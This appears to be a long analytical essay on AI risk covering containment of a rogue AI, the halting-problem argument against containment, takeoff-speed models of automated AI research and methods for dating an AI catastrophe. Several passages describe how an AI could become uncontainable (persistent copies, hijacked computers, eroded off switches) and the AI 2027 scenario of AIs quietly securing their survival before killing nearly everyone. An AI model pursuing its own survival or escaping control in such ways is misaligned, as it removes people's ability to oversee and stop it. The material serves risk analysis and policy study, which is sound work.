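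Caution is justified because a government could start a war if it blamed a rival state for an accident, or leave itself undefended if it mistook a rival's attack for an accident. Vermeer's pulse is the extreme case of a measure that other countries would have to understand in advance.

Many experts expect little from governments. In early 2025, RAND surveyed 24 American specialists in AI technology and policy for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*. They were sceptical about most of the legal measures it asked about, and grew more sceptical over three rounds of questions. RAND concluded that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

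However, these complaints are mostly about how slowly governments make policy, and an emergency response can be much faster. After the Flash Crash, the exchanges agreed that same evening on which trades to cancel, while regulators took far longer to change the rules. Much of the response to a rogue AI also wouldn't require a treaty, because each company can disconnect its own network and each cloud provider can suspend its own customers. But this kind of response leaves gaps. If 49 countries cleaned up their networks and a fiftieth refused, the system could survive there and return.

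Even inside one company, deciding how to respond to a threat takes longer than detecting it. Help Net Security quotes Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, as saying that an alert can arrive within seconds while the decision to take an important system offline "can still take an hour". MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* cites research by the security company Elastic, which found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. Elastic sells defensive software and benefits from alarming figures, but even if the real average were half an hour, an hour of deliberation would be too long.

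CISA addressed this delay in an alert issued on 30 November 2026, after responding to numerous AI-driven intrusions at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. It urged organisations to name the people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident and to rehearse their plans regularly. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, identifies this advance authorisation as one of the alert's main demands.

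The alert covers intrusions by criminals and spies who use AI as a tool, not accidents. Its advice also applies to accidents, because the person on duty faces the same choice and may not know whether an intrusion is an attack or an accident. Advance approval works best for steps that cause little disruption and can be reversed. Few governments would let an official on the night shift disconnect a country from the internet. Roth prefers to reduce the number of decisions by removing services, accounts and connections that nobody really needs.

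### What computability theory rules out

Some people argue that these practical questions don't matter because mathematics has already proved containment impossible. The claim comes from *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, in which Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue that total containment is impossible in principle because of fundamental limits on computing. An early version of the paper dates from 2016.

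The proof adapts a famous result about computers known as the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly predict, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually finish or run forever. The step from there to AI takes a short argument by contradiction:

1. Suppose that somebody has written a perfect checker. Given any program and its input, it always answers correctly whether running the program would harm people.
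2. Take any harmless program P and build a new program that first runs P and then, if P finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm if P finishes, and does no harm if P runs forever.
4. By asking whether the new program is harmful, the checker would therefore reveal whether P finishes.
5. That would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. So the perfect checker can't exist.

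The press release *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, from the Max Planck Society, which was involved in the research, states that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would harm the world. It adds that people may not be able to tell when a superintelligent machine has arrived, because deciding whether a machine is more intelligent than humans is limited in the same way.

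The proof rules out a checker that always gives a correct answer for every possible program. Containing one particular system requires much less. It is easy to show that some programs finish, such as one that adds two numbers and stops, even though no method works for all programs. The same reasoning shows that no software can perfectly identify every computer virus, but antivirus software is still useful.

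A cautious checker avoids the contradiction because it is allowed to answer "don't know". It could approve a program only if it can prove the program is safe, and block everything else. If it blocks any program it hasn't proved safe within, say, an hour, it always reaches a decision. It will wrongly block many harmless programs, including some versions of the program in step 2, but if its proofs are sound it will never approve a harmful one. This is consistent with Turing's result, which implies only that a checker that never approves a harmful program will block some harmless ones.

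People can also contain a program without predicting what it will do. A computer with no network connection can't send e-mail whatever program it runs, and one without electricity can't run any. A rule that stops every program after ten minutes works even if nobody can tell which programs would have gone on forever. (Strictly speaking, real computers also have finite memory, which makes the halting problem solvable for them in principle. The number of possible memory states is so enormous that this is no help in practice.)

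The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge gave a similar reply shortly after the paper appeared. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) maintains that the argument doesn't rule out practical work on the foundations of safety in future AI systems.

The result still has some practical force, because it means nobody can honestly sell a universal test for whether an AI system is harmless. Caution also becomes harder as people want more from the system. A checker could approve a program that only sorts invoices, but it would nearly always return "don't know" for an agent that browses the web, writes software and spends money. The agent's owners must then give up most of its usefulness or accept a risk that nobody can rule out. Disconnecting it from the network would be safe but would defeat its purpose. The obstacle to cautious containment is therefore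 usually people's desire to use the system and their dependence on it, rather than the mathematics.

### What separates a containable system from an uncontainable one

An AI system can be contained if its owners, or the owners of the machines it runs on, can find every working copy, stop those copies faster than new ones appear, manage without the system in the meantime, and act without a long debate first. It can no longer be contained when enough of these conditions fail together. The three systems below differ widely in how many of the conditions they meet.

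| Condition | OpenAI's agents of July 2026 | Amodei's forecast swarm | Vermeer's rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the system runs | Models at OpenAI, some code on other companies' servers | Hijacked computers across the internet, possibly directed from a data centre | Worldwide |
| Whether people can remove it | Yes, after missing some routes and keys | With difficulty, since the botnet is "persistent" | Probably not with existing tools |
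| What people lose by stopping it | Some test results | Parts of the internet during the cleanup | Power, communications and other essential services |
| Who has to act | Two companies | Many network owners and providers | Governments, quickly and in concert |
| Whether it needs people to keep it running | Yes | Probably, for electricity and repairs | No, by assumption |

At present, people do nearly all the work of replacing failed chips, fuelling power stations and keeping data centres cool. An AI system that wrecked the economy would soon wreck its own supply of electricity and spare parts. This doesn't protect people from severe harm, because a faulty system won't necessarily take its own survival into account. But it makes a permanent loss of control much less likely for as long as machines can't maintain themselves, because people could withhold the labour the system depends on.

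The conditions can also fail one at a time, without an accident to draw attention to them. For example, capable models become small enough to run on ordinary hardware, a company dismisses the last employees who could do the work by hand, or an agent receives a permanent password because temporary ones are inconvenient. After each change, the system seems to follow instructions as well as before. People would not discover that the off switch had stopped working until they needed it, unless they had already tested it by turning the system off for a day and checking that nothing was still running.

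## How takeoff models estimate the speed of AI progress

Amodei's forecast of a swarm that nobody can remove depends on AI agents improving a great deal within 6 to 12 months. How likely that is depends on takeoff speed. Nobody has watched a complete takeoff, so forecasters estimate its speed with mathematical models of AI research.

The models describe a feedback loop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) divides it into two steps. First, AI systems become better and faster at AI research, which has the same effect as hiring more researchers. Then this larger workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again.

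AI researchers could greatly outnumber human ones. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has the computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or roughly one working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, or 2 million to 200 million with the tenfold error either way that Chan and colleagues allow for. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

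### The growth equation

Many takeoff models adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. For AI software, it can take this form:

g = a × E^λ × S^(−β)

- **g** is the growth rate of software.
- **S** is the level of software, meaning how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do.
- **E** is research effort, or the number of researchers, whether human or artificial.
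- **λ** (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If they duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1.
- **β** (beta) describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves.
- **a** is a constant that sets the scale.

If the number of researchers stays the same, g falls as S rises, because the easy ideas run out. Full automation changes this, since the researchers are then software themselves. With a fixed stock of computers, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to S. If S starts at 1 and g0 is the growth rate at that moment, the equation becomes:

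g = g0 × S^k, where k = λ − β

The returns to research effort are r = λ/β, so k also equals λ(1 − 1/r). If r is above 1, k is positive and progress speeds up, because each improvement adds more research than the next one requires. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant rate, and if r is below 1, it slows down.

The time until progress is ten times as fast follows from the same equation. Since g is proportional to S^k and S grows at the rate g, g itself grows at the rate k × g. This means that 1/g falls in a straight line, by k every year. It starts at 1/g0 and has to reach one tenth of that, a drop of 0.9/g0. Therefore:

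time to a tenfold pace = 0.9 ÷ (k × g0)

Suppose λ is 1 and g0 is 1.1 a year, which means software efficiency triples annually. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses that growth rate, which comes from a 2024 study of language models.

| r | k | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Software improvement needed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
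| 1 or below | 0 or negative | Never | None is enough |
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 4.9 years | 1,000,000-fold |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 2.5 years | 1,000-fold |
| 1.9 | 0.47 | 1.7 years | About 130-fold |

Low values of r call for caution because of how much software would have to improve. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because software will run into computational and physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are. If software could improve only 10,000-fold, progress would never exceed about 4.6 times its original pace at r = 1.2. At r = 1.5, it would reach well over ten times its original pace.

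The equation also breaks down if extended too far. At r = 1.5, the growth rate becomes infinite after about 2.7 years, only three months after it has risen tenfold. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure that anybody in the field believes this would actually happen. Such a model can still be useful if it fits a large part of the rise before it fails.

### Why Chan and colleagues get about 1.5 years

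Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that progress would reach ten times today's pace within about 1.5 years of full automation. This is faster than in any row of the table, although the range of r is the same. Their supplement shows that the difference comes from λ and the starting pace.

They average the estimates for the three areas, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. They also assume that software efficiency doubles in 4.5 months, which means that it grows more than sixfold a year instead of threefold. The effect of each change is easy to calculate:

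- With r = 1.39 and the table's other assumptions, the tenfold rise takes about 2.9 years.
- Raising λ from 1 to 1.40, with the same r, shortens it to 2.1 years.
- Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months shortens it to about 15 months.

Chan and colleagues arrive at 17 months because they assume the whole first doubling takes 4.5 months. Progress would already be speeding up during that doubling, so if it started at the pace I just described, it would take slightly less than four months.

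A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe because it means that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, yet Chan and colleagues warn that added researchers may duplicate each other's efforts. Tadepalli doesn't allow λ to exceed 1 in his model. Setting λ to 1 while keeping Chan and colleagues' r and starting pace gives about 21 months, so their conclusion doesn't depend much on λ and depends more on the starting pace.

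The calculation also assumes that progress at the moment of full automation is no faster than today. But if millions of AI researchers joined a few thousand people, the speed of progress could also jump. The equation can't reliably predict the size of that jump. With λ = 1, it implies that two thousand times as many researchers would make progress two thousand times as fast, which is absurd. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested such equations only against growth of a few percent a year.

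### The AI Futures Model

The calculation by Chan and colleagues starts at full automation. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts with today's AI and follows a leading AI company through three stages:

1. **Automating coding.** This stage ends with the automated coder, which can replace the company's whole coding staff. The forecasters estimate its date by extrapolating the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. They adjust for slower growth in computing power and for AI's own help with research.
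2. **Automating research taste.** Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends with an AI that matches the best human researcher and makes all human researchers at the company obsolete.
3. **The intelligence explosion.** AI now does all the research. The main milestone is superintelligence, which the project defines by a gap: its lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

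In the third stage, the company has plenty of coders but too little computing power for experiments, so better coding helps less and less. Better research taste, the skill of choosing experiments, helps more. Under the forecasters' median assumptions, taste improves more slowly than ideas get harder to find. If nothing else improved, each doubling of AI's boost to research would therefore take 20% longer than the one before. If the first doubling took six months, the fifth would take just over a year. In 38% of the simulations, however, the doublings get faster. Takeoff can continue even when they don't, because the model also lets the company's computing power grow.

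Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, published his estimates in December 2025. With his assumptions, the model gives a 26% chance of getting from the automated coder to superintelligence within one year and a 43% chance within three. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model omits the automation of chip production and the wider economy, and because companies could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. His adjusted estimates leave a 40% chance that the transition takes longer than three years or never happens.

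Lifland based the 17 points he added to the three-year figure on his judgement rather than the model. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo also trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on when the automated coder will arrive. He thinks disagreements about how to model takeoff matter more at this stage than evidence about particular numbers. By the project's own account, only some of those numbers rest on data and the others are intuitive guesses.

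The group's forecasts have changed a lot. In its earlier model, published with the scenario *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. Only 17% of the new simulations are that fast. The forecasters also found that their earlier model of when coding would be automated had not properly accounted for diminishing returns. Fixing this and other problems made their median date for full coding automation three to five years later.

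The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved the project's dates slightly earlier and made the forecasters somewhat more confident. In the model, an earlier start tends to come with a shorter takeoff, but Kokotajlo isn't sure that it should. If the automated coder comes late, companies will have far more computing power by then, and takeoff could be extremely fast.

### Davidson's 2023 estimates and METR's simpler model

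Both the AI Futures Model and the equation above draw partly on Tom Davidson's work for the funder Open Philanthropy. In 2023 he estimated the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. He assumed AI would reach the second level by 2100.

| Length of takeoff | Davidson's probability in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | About 10% |
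| Under 1 year | About 25% |
| Under 3 years | About 50% |
| Under 10 years | About 80% |

When he counted only tasks in AI research, his estimate of the chance that takeoff would last less than a year fell from 25% to 10%, solely because the takeoff then started earlier. AI would probably automate its own field first, so it would already be doing more than 20% of AI research by the time it could do 20% of the economy's tasks.

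Davidson's numbers look similar to Lifland's but cover a different interval. Lifland's interval runs from an AI that replaces all the coders at a leading company to superintelligence, while Davidson's ends with AI at the level of a human professional. He thought superintelligence would probably follow in less than another year. According to the AI Futures Project, his model originally predicted general AI in 2040, but predicts it in the late 2020s or early 2030s when updated for the faster progress since then.

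Thomas Kwa of METR built a simpler model in February 2026. His model, described in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa's main complaint about the larger model is that changing one uncertain parameter, how much harder each doubling of task length is than the last, can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

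Kwa deliberately makes cautious assumptions: AI never automates all of AI research, it can't take over the remaining human tasks, and its ability to automate doesn't accelerate by itself. Even so, AI does 99% of AI research by 2032 in his median simulation, and in most simulations research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. So AI progress could be dramatic even if it never became self-sustaining. Much of the rise in output comes from continued growth in computing power, which Kwa takes as given.

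He says the model forecasts when research will be automated, not takeoff. He spent about 15 hours on it and based its parameters on educated guesses. This is weak support for his view that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people slow it down.

### Diminishing returns

The oldest objection to a fast takeoff is that ideas get harder to find. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. The philosopher David Thorstad makes this one of his main arguments against the singularity hypothesis. AI research has already used up some easy gains that can't be repeated. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

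The reply is that an automated workforce would also grow, and r measures whether it would grow fast enough. The central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 suggest that it would. But the three 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and the first two include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

The estimates could also be wrong in ways that the intervals don't capture. Computing power grew rapidly in the years the data cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high computing power but small ones at low. If bigger computers did contribute, r would be lower with computing power fixed than the historical data suggest. The estimates also use the number of people publishing papers as a measure of research effort, which could bias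 r in either direction.

Other omissions could make the estimates too low. Most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training, such as better tools. They also treat a smarter AI as equivalent to many ordinary ones, although a thousand mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one brilliant researcher has. Diminishing returns are a serious obstacle, but the evidence slightly favours AI being able to overcome them if nothing else gets in the way.

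### Computing power for experiments

AI systems that do research need computing power both to run and to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If the number of researchers rises a thousandfold but the number of computers stays the same, each researcher has a thousandth as much computing power for experiments.

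How much this matters depends on whether small experiments can teach researchers about large models. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. In that case, more efficient software wouldn't help, because although each experiment would take less compute, the leading models would become effectively larger and the experiments would have to grow with them.

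Chan and colleagues reply that researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments and may get better at it. They add that AI researchers could choose projects that need more thought and less computing. Both replies are reasonable, but neither has much data to support it.

Kwa assumes that labour accounts for only 12% to 35% of progress and computing power for the rest. Under this assumption, a hundredfold increase in research labour with the same computers makes progress only about 1.6 to 5 times as fast. Putting the midpoints of his ranges into the growth equation gives an r of about 0.3, far below the 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan and colleagues cite. His parameters are guesses, so this doesn't refute the higher estimates, but anyone who accepts those estimates has to believe that researchers can make good progress without many more computers.

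The same problem can affect the finished models. Cunningham and colleagues describe evidence that many past software improvements work best at large scale. In an extreme case, better software stops helping once it has outgrown the computing power used for training, and capability stagnates until companies build more data centres. Takeoff would then continue only as fast as companies could build them. Local opposition can prevent construction, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

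### Running out of data

AI models learned most of what they know from text on the internet. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of such text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for an AI that is already better than they are.

In mathematics and coding, developers get around this by having a model make many attempts at a problem, checking them by computer, and having the model learn from the ones that worked. AI research suits this method quite well, because an AI can change a training program and measure whether the result improves. Biology suits it less well, because a laboratory may need weeks to test an idea.

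Lack of data may therefore make takeoff uneven instead of preventing it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which are useful for improving AI software, from broad ones, useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. AI's ability to make AI more efficient could improve at an accelerating pace while its ability to run a business or design a drug improved slowly. A narrow takeoff could later spread to broad capabilities, for example if the AI discovered how to learn from far less data.

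### Tasks that resist automation

If AI did 90% of research tasks instantly and people still did the other 10% at their usual speed, research would be only ten times as fast. If AI did 99%, it would be a hundred times as fast. A few tasks that are hard to automate, such as deciding which questions are worth asking, could therefore limit the speed of research as a whole.

Tadepalli shows that this doesn't necessarily prevent an intelligence explosion. In his model, AI never automates everything, but the share of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking, which raises the limit. People can also concentrate on the tasks that remain. With the values he uses, halving the human share raises the limit almost sixfold. Whether an explosion occurs depends on how quickly that share shrinks.

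Raising the limit doesn't help without enough AI labour to reach it. Tadepalli therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of work that AI gets out of each unit of computing power. Each has its own version of r, which must be above 1. He estimates 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide ranges that both extend below 1. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of his simulations.

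This is why his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion is close to 50%. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten. His model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so the chance would be lower if either were a serious constraint.

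If AI can't improve some tasks, there could also be a short burst of progress that then stops. For example, training a model might involve two processes that each use half of the computing power. If AI nearly eliminates the computing power needed for the first but can't improve the second, the total falls by about half and then hardly changes. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and think that some are likely, because AI is better at improving processes whose results it can check easily. From the outside, a growth spurt could at first look just like an intelligence explosion.

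### Long training runs

The growth equation assumes that every improvement goes back into research immediately. In practice, the largest training runs can take three months or more, and the next generation of AI researchers doesn't exist until the run finishes.

Ord calls the time one pass through the feedback loop takes the generation time. He proves that if it can't fall below some minimum, growth never becomes infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is, though it can still be faster than exponential. In the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, if AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, the faster researchers need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. Eventually each doubling would have to take less than a second, and no factory or training run could be that fast.

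A minimum generation time also slows takeoff long before the modelled pace of progress becomes infinite. In the table's r = 1.5 case, the pace rises tenfold in 2.5 years. If AI researchers improve only when a new model is released, the same rise takes almost four years with releases every three months, and more than five with releases every six months. These figures probably exaggerate the delay, because developers can use some improvements between releases, such as software that runs an existing model with less compute.

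Adding more researchers can't remove this limit. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) calculates how fast improvements can compound at most when each takes a fixed time to improve later research. If a cycle lasts six months and each produces 1.5 times as much improvement as the last, the amount of improvement per cycle takes at least about ten months to double. Shortening the cycle to three months would halve that minimum.

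Chan and colleagues reply that developers can keep improving a model after its main training, and that more efficient methods shorten the training itself. Each cycle of improvement would still take some time, but an intelligence explosion doesn't need infinite growth. Long training runs are therefore a better argument against a takeoff of days or weeks than against one of a year or two.

### How strong the feedback loop is now

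AI does a growing share of AI research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. This doesn't establish that AI progress is self-reinforcing. Burtsev points out that more money, computers or staff can also make progress fast, and that a self-reinforcing process may at first be too slow to notice.

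Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop directly. They asked how much a small improvement in AI raises research productivity, and whether that increase is enough to produce a larger improvement next time. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They roughly calculated that the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive.

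Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 9% for recent years. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, so they conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining. Anthropic likewise reports in its September 2026 system card that it found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI.

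The conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests, because an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the last eight points had brought all of the gain, the figure for those eight would be 19%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues do think the effect of each point is growing.

The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on how fast software efficiency has been improving. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples every year, but they also cite an estimate that it grows tenfold when all parts of the development process are counted. If they used that estimate and changed nothing else, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. The same uncertainty dominates Tadepalli's simulations. AI companies could reduce it by publishing how much computing power they use to train each model and how they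 divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI researchers.

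## From a takeoff model to a time of catastrophe

A takeoff model can estimate when AI research will run ten times as fast, or when superintelligence will arrive. Neither event harms anyone by itself. Eli Lifland's 30% chance of getting from the automated coder to superintelligence within a year isn't a 30% chance of a catastrophe in that year. To turn a takeoff estimate into a time to catastrophe, a forecaster has to add five things:

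1. **A start date.** A one-year takeoff ends in 2028 if it begins in 2027, and in 2041 if it begins in 2040.
2. **The level of capability that suffices.** A catastrophe may require superintelligence, or a much weaker AI may be enough.
3. **Time to gain access and resources.** An AI that knows how to black out a continent can't do so until it gets into the control systems.
4. **Time to act.** Some kinds of damage take seconds, while others require factories.
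5. **The probability of each step.** An AI may never get access, or may never do anything catastrophic with it.

Without the probabilities, a forecast describes only how long a catastrophe would take if it happened.

### Dating a catastrophe with a story

The best-known scenario that puts a date on an AI catastrophe is *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in 2025. In the version that ends badly, AI takes over coding in 2027 and becomes superintelligent about a year later. AI-built robots then build more robots, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explained how the group chose these years in an interview on the AXRP podcast, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*.

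The start date came mostly from judgement. When the group began writing in early 2024, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median estimate of roughly 2027 for AI that could do essentially all human work. By the time of publication his median had moved later, and Lifland's was around 2031. The whole team still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years, and moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. The group produced its numerical forecasts of timelines and takeoff fairly late in the project. It used them to help space out the milestones, but otherwise mainly to explain its reasoning.

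Those forecasts depend heavily on the assumption that each doubling in the length of coding tasks AI can complete will be easier than the last. That length has been doubling every few months, and Lifland expects the doublings to get easier because AI should eventually beat people at tasks of any length. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 40 months. If each takes only 1% less, they take more than 33 years. The group's model uses computing power and better algorithms instead of months, but it is sensitive to this assumption in the same way. Lifland told AXRP that the shape of the curve these doublings follow is very hard to determine and that he set it partly by intuition. In the original forecast he gave shortening doublings a 45% chance, and has since raised that to about 90%.

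In the scenario, catastrophe comes more than two years after superintelligence, so the wait is longer than the takeoff. Lifland explains that the AIs are "not in a rush". They first make sure they can survive without people. Until then, they stay inside the company that built them. It has far more computing power than they could quietly seize elsewhere, and people there hand them more and more decisions. A faulty system with no plan wouldn't wait like this, so the delay applies only to a deliberate takeover.

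A story is also a poor way to forecast accidents. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance each month. A writer who always chooses the likeliest development will leave it out every month, even though the chance of at least one such event in five years is 84%. He thinks the group probably included too few extraordinary events. Severe accidents are such events, so their absence from a scenario isn't evidence that they are unlikely.

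### Planning on the first 10%

If being late is fatal, the median is a poor date to plan on, because safety measures ready only by then would be too late in half of all cases. In *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, Turchin (2021) would plan instead on the date by which dangerous AI has a 10% chance of existing, which he puts before 2030. He compares AI to a bridge, where engineers need to know the earliest time it could collapse, not the average time. He stresses that his date is an earliest date and not a prediction.

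He uses "dangerous AI" to mean AI that makes a global catastrophe technically possible, whether it acts alone or helps people build weapons. It needn't be superintelligent. He expects the required capability to fall as other technologies improve, because better tools for reading and writing DNA, for example, leave less for the AI to work out. On this view, a forecaster who waits for superintelligence could be watching for the wrong milestone. However, a catastrophe may not happen until years after it becomes possible, if it happens at all.

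Turchin's evidence for the date is uneven. He cites a survey in which experts' estimated chance of human-level AI rises by about 1.25 percentage points a year from 2018, reaching 10% in 2026. Elsewhere he proposes planning for the year the chance reaches 5%, which is 2022, so the choice of threshold moves the date by four years. He also uses long-run historical trends that reach infinity around 2030, though one of these originally gave 2004. He acknowledges that some of the earliest predictions, for 2021 and 2022, were wrong.

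If an early date passes without a catastrophe, that doesn't refute the method, since a 10% chance means no catastrophe nine times out of ten. This makes such forecasts hard to test, but they can still guide decisions. If a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $100 billion, a 10% chance of that loss justifies it. Turchin warns that rushed measures, such as a quick attempt to ban AI, would probably fail and could damage slower work on safety. His argument therefore best supports precautions that remain useful if dangerous AI arrives late, such as backups and tight limits on what agents can access.

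### Conditions for a catastrophe

Knowing when dangerous AI could exist still leaves open what has to happen next. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, set this out in a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to trace how a nuclear plant or other complex system could fail. Their failure is a takeover by an AI that has improved itself, and six conditions must all hold for it to occur:

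1. An AI can become superintelligent by improving itself.
2. Somebody builds the "seed AI" that starts the process.
3. Containment fails, and the superintelligence gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world.
4. People fail to give it safe goals.
5. It doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities because they consider the numbers too uncertain, but the structure of their model is still informative. If each condition had a 90% chance of holding once the earlier ones held, there would be a 53% chance that all six held. At 50% each, the chance would be less than 2%, so moderate disagreements about each step can produce a very large disagreement about the outcome. Alternative routes raise the overall probability, since somebody could build the seed AI from a new design or by copying a human brain, and either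 would be enough.

The fault tree gives no date, but Barrett and Baum say that an early seed AI might take off more slowly because it would run on less advanced hardware, and people could then contain it more easily. They would also have had less time to learn how to make its goals safe. The AI Futures Project's model instead pairs an early start with a short takeoff. Lifland argues that early success would suggest AI doesn't need much more computing power or many more new ideas to improve. Both could be right, since an early automated coder would be evidence that progress is easy, while the shortage of hardware would still slow it down.

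Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, concentrates on speed. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, asks what would let a new superintelligence cause a catastrophe within minutes to a couple of weeks. His answer also has six conditions:

1. A superintelligent AI exists.
2. It either already knows enough to cause a catastrophe or lacks some of the knowledge.
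3. If it lacks knowledge, it acquires the rest quickly.
4. It quickly turns what it knows into control, meaning the permissions, tools and physical access it needs.
5. Enough knowledge and control together make it capable of a catastrophe.
6. It quickly misuses that capability.

Barrett and Baum's fault tree lists conditions that are all necessary for a takeover, so blocking any one of them prevents it. Luuk's conditions, by contrast, are together sufficient for a fast catastrophe but not necessary. If one fails, a catastrophe could still happen slowly or by accident. He gives the example of an experiment that sets off a runaway process without anyone misusing it. Multiplying the probabilities of his conditions would therefore give the chance of only one kind of catastrophe.

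| Method | What it gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario (*AI 2027*) | A catastrophe in 2030 | Most of the unlikely events that could change the date |
| Early tail (Turchin) | A 10% chance of dangerous AI before 2030 | The time from possible to actual catastrophe |
| Fault tree (Barrett and Baum) | Six conditions for a takeover | Probabilities and durations |
| Chain of conditions (Luuk) | Six conditions for a fast catastrophe | Unintended and slow catastrophes |

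### Whether a smarter AI could hurry its experiments

Luuk's main argument is that a superintelligence would often lack knowledge it could get only by experiment, and that experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. A new drug, for example, needs days or weeks of synthesis, weeks or months of toxicity tests and years of clinical trials. If a catastrophe required a new physical technology, the AI would have to wait for experimental results.

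He tested the idea in a simulation in which an agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis and tests it. Some hypotheses can't be tested until the agent has confirmed others, and many lead nowhere. The agent's intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks at random. If a share r of the hypotheses is useful, the chance of picking a useful one is:

chance of a useful test = β + (1 − β) × r

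Every test takes the same time for every agent, so a smarter agent gains only by wasting fewer tests. Luuk gives an ordinary agent a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one 0.9. If half of the hypotheses are useful, the smarter agent succeeds with 95% of its tests and the ordinary agent with 55%, which makes the smarter agent 1.7 times as fast. If only one in a hundred is useful, the smarter agent is 8.3 times as fast. With these values of β, it can never be more than nine times as fast, because 0.9 is nine times 0.1.

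The results of the simulation, each an average of 100 runs, stay below that limit:

| Situation | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge exists, few dead ends | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 times |
| Most knowledge exists, many dead ends | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 times |
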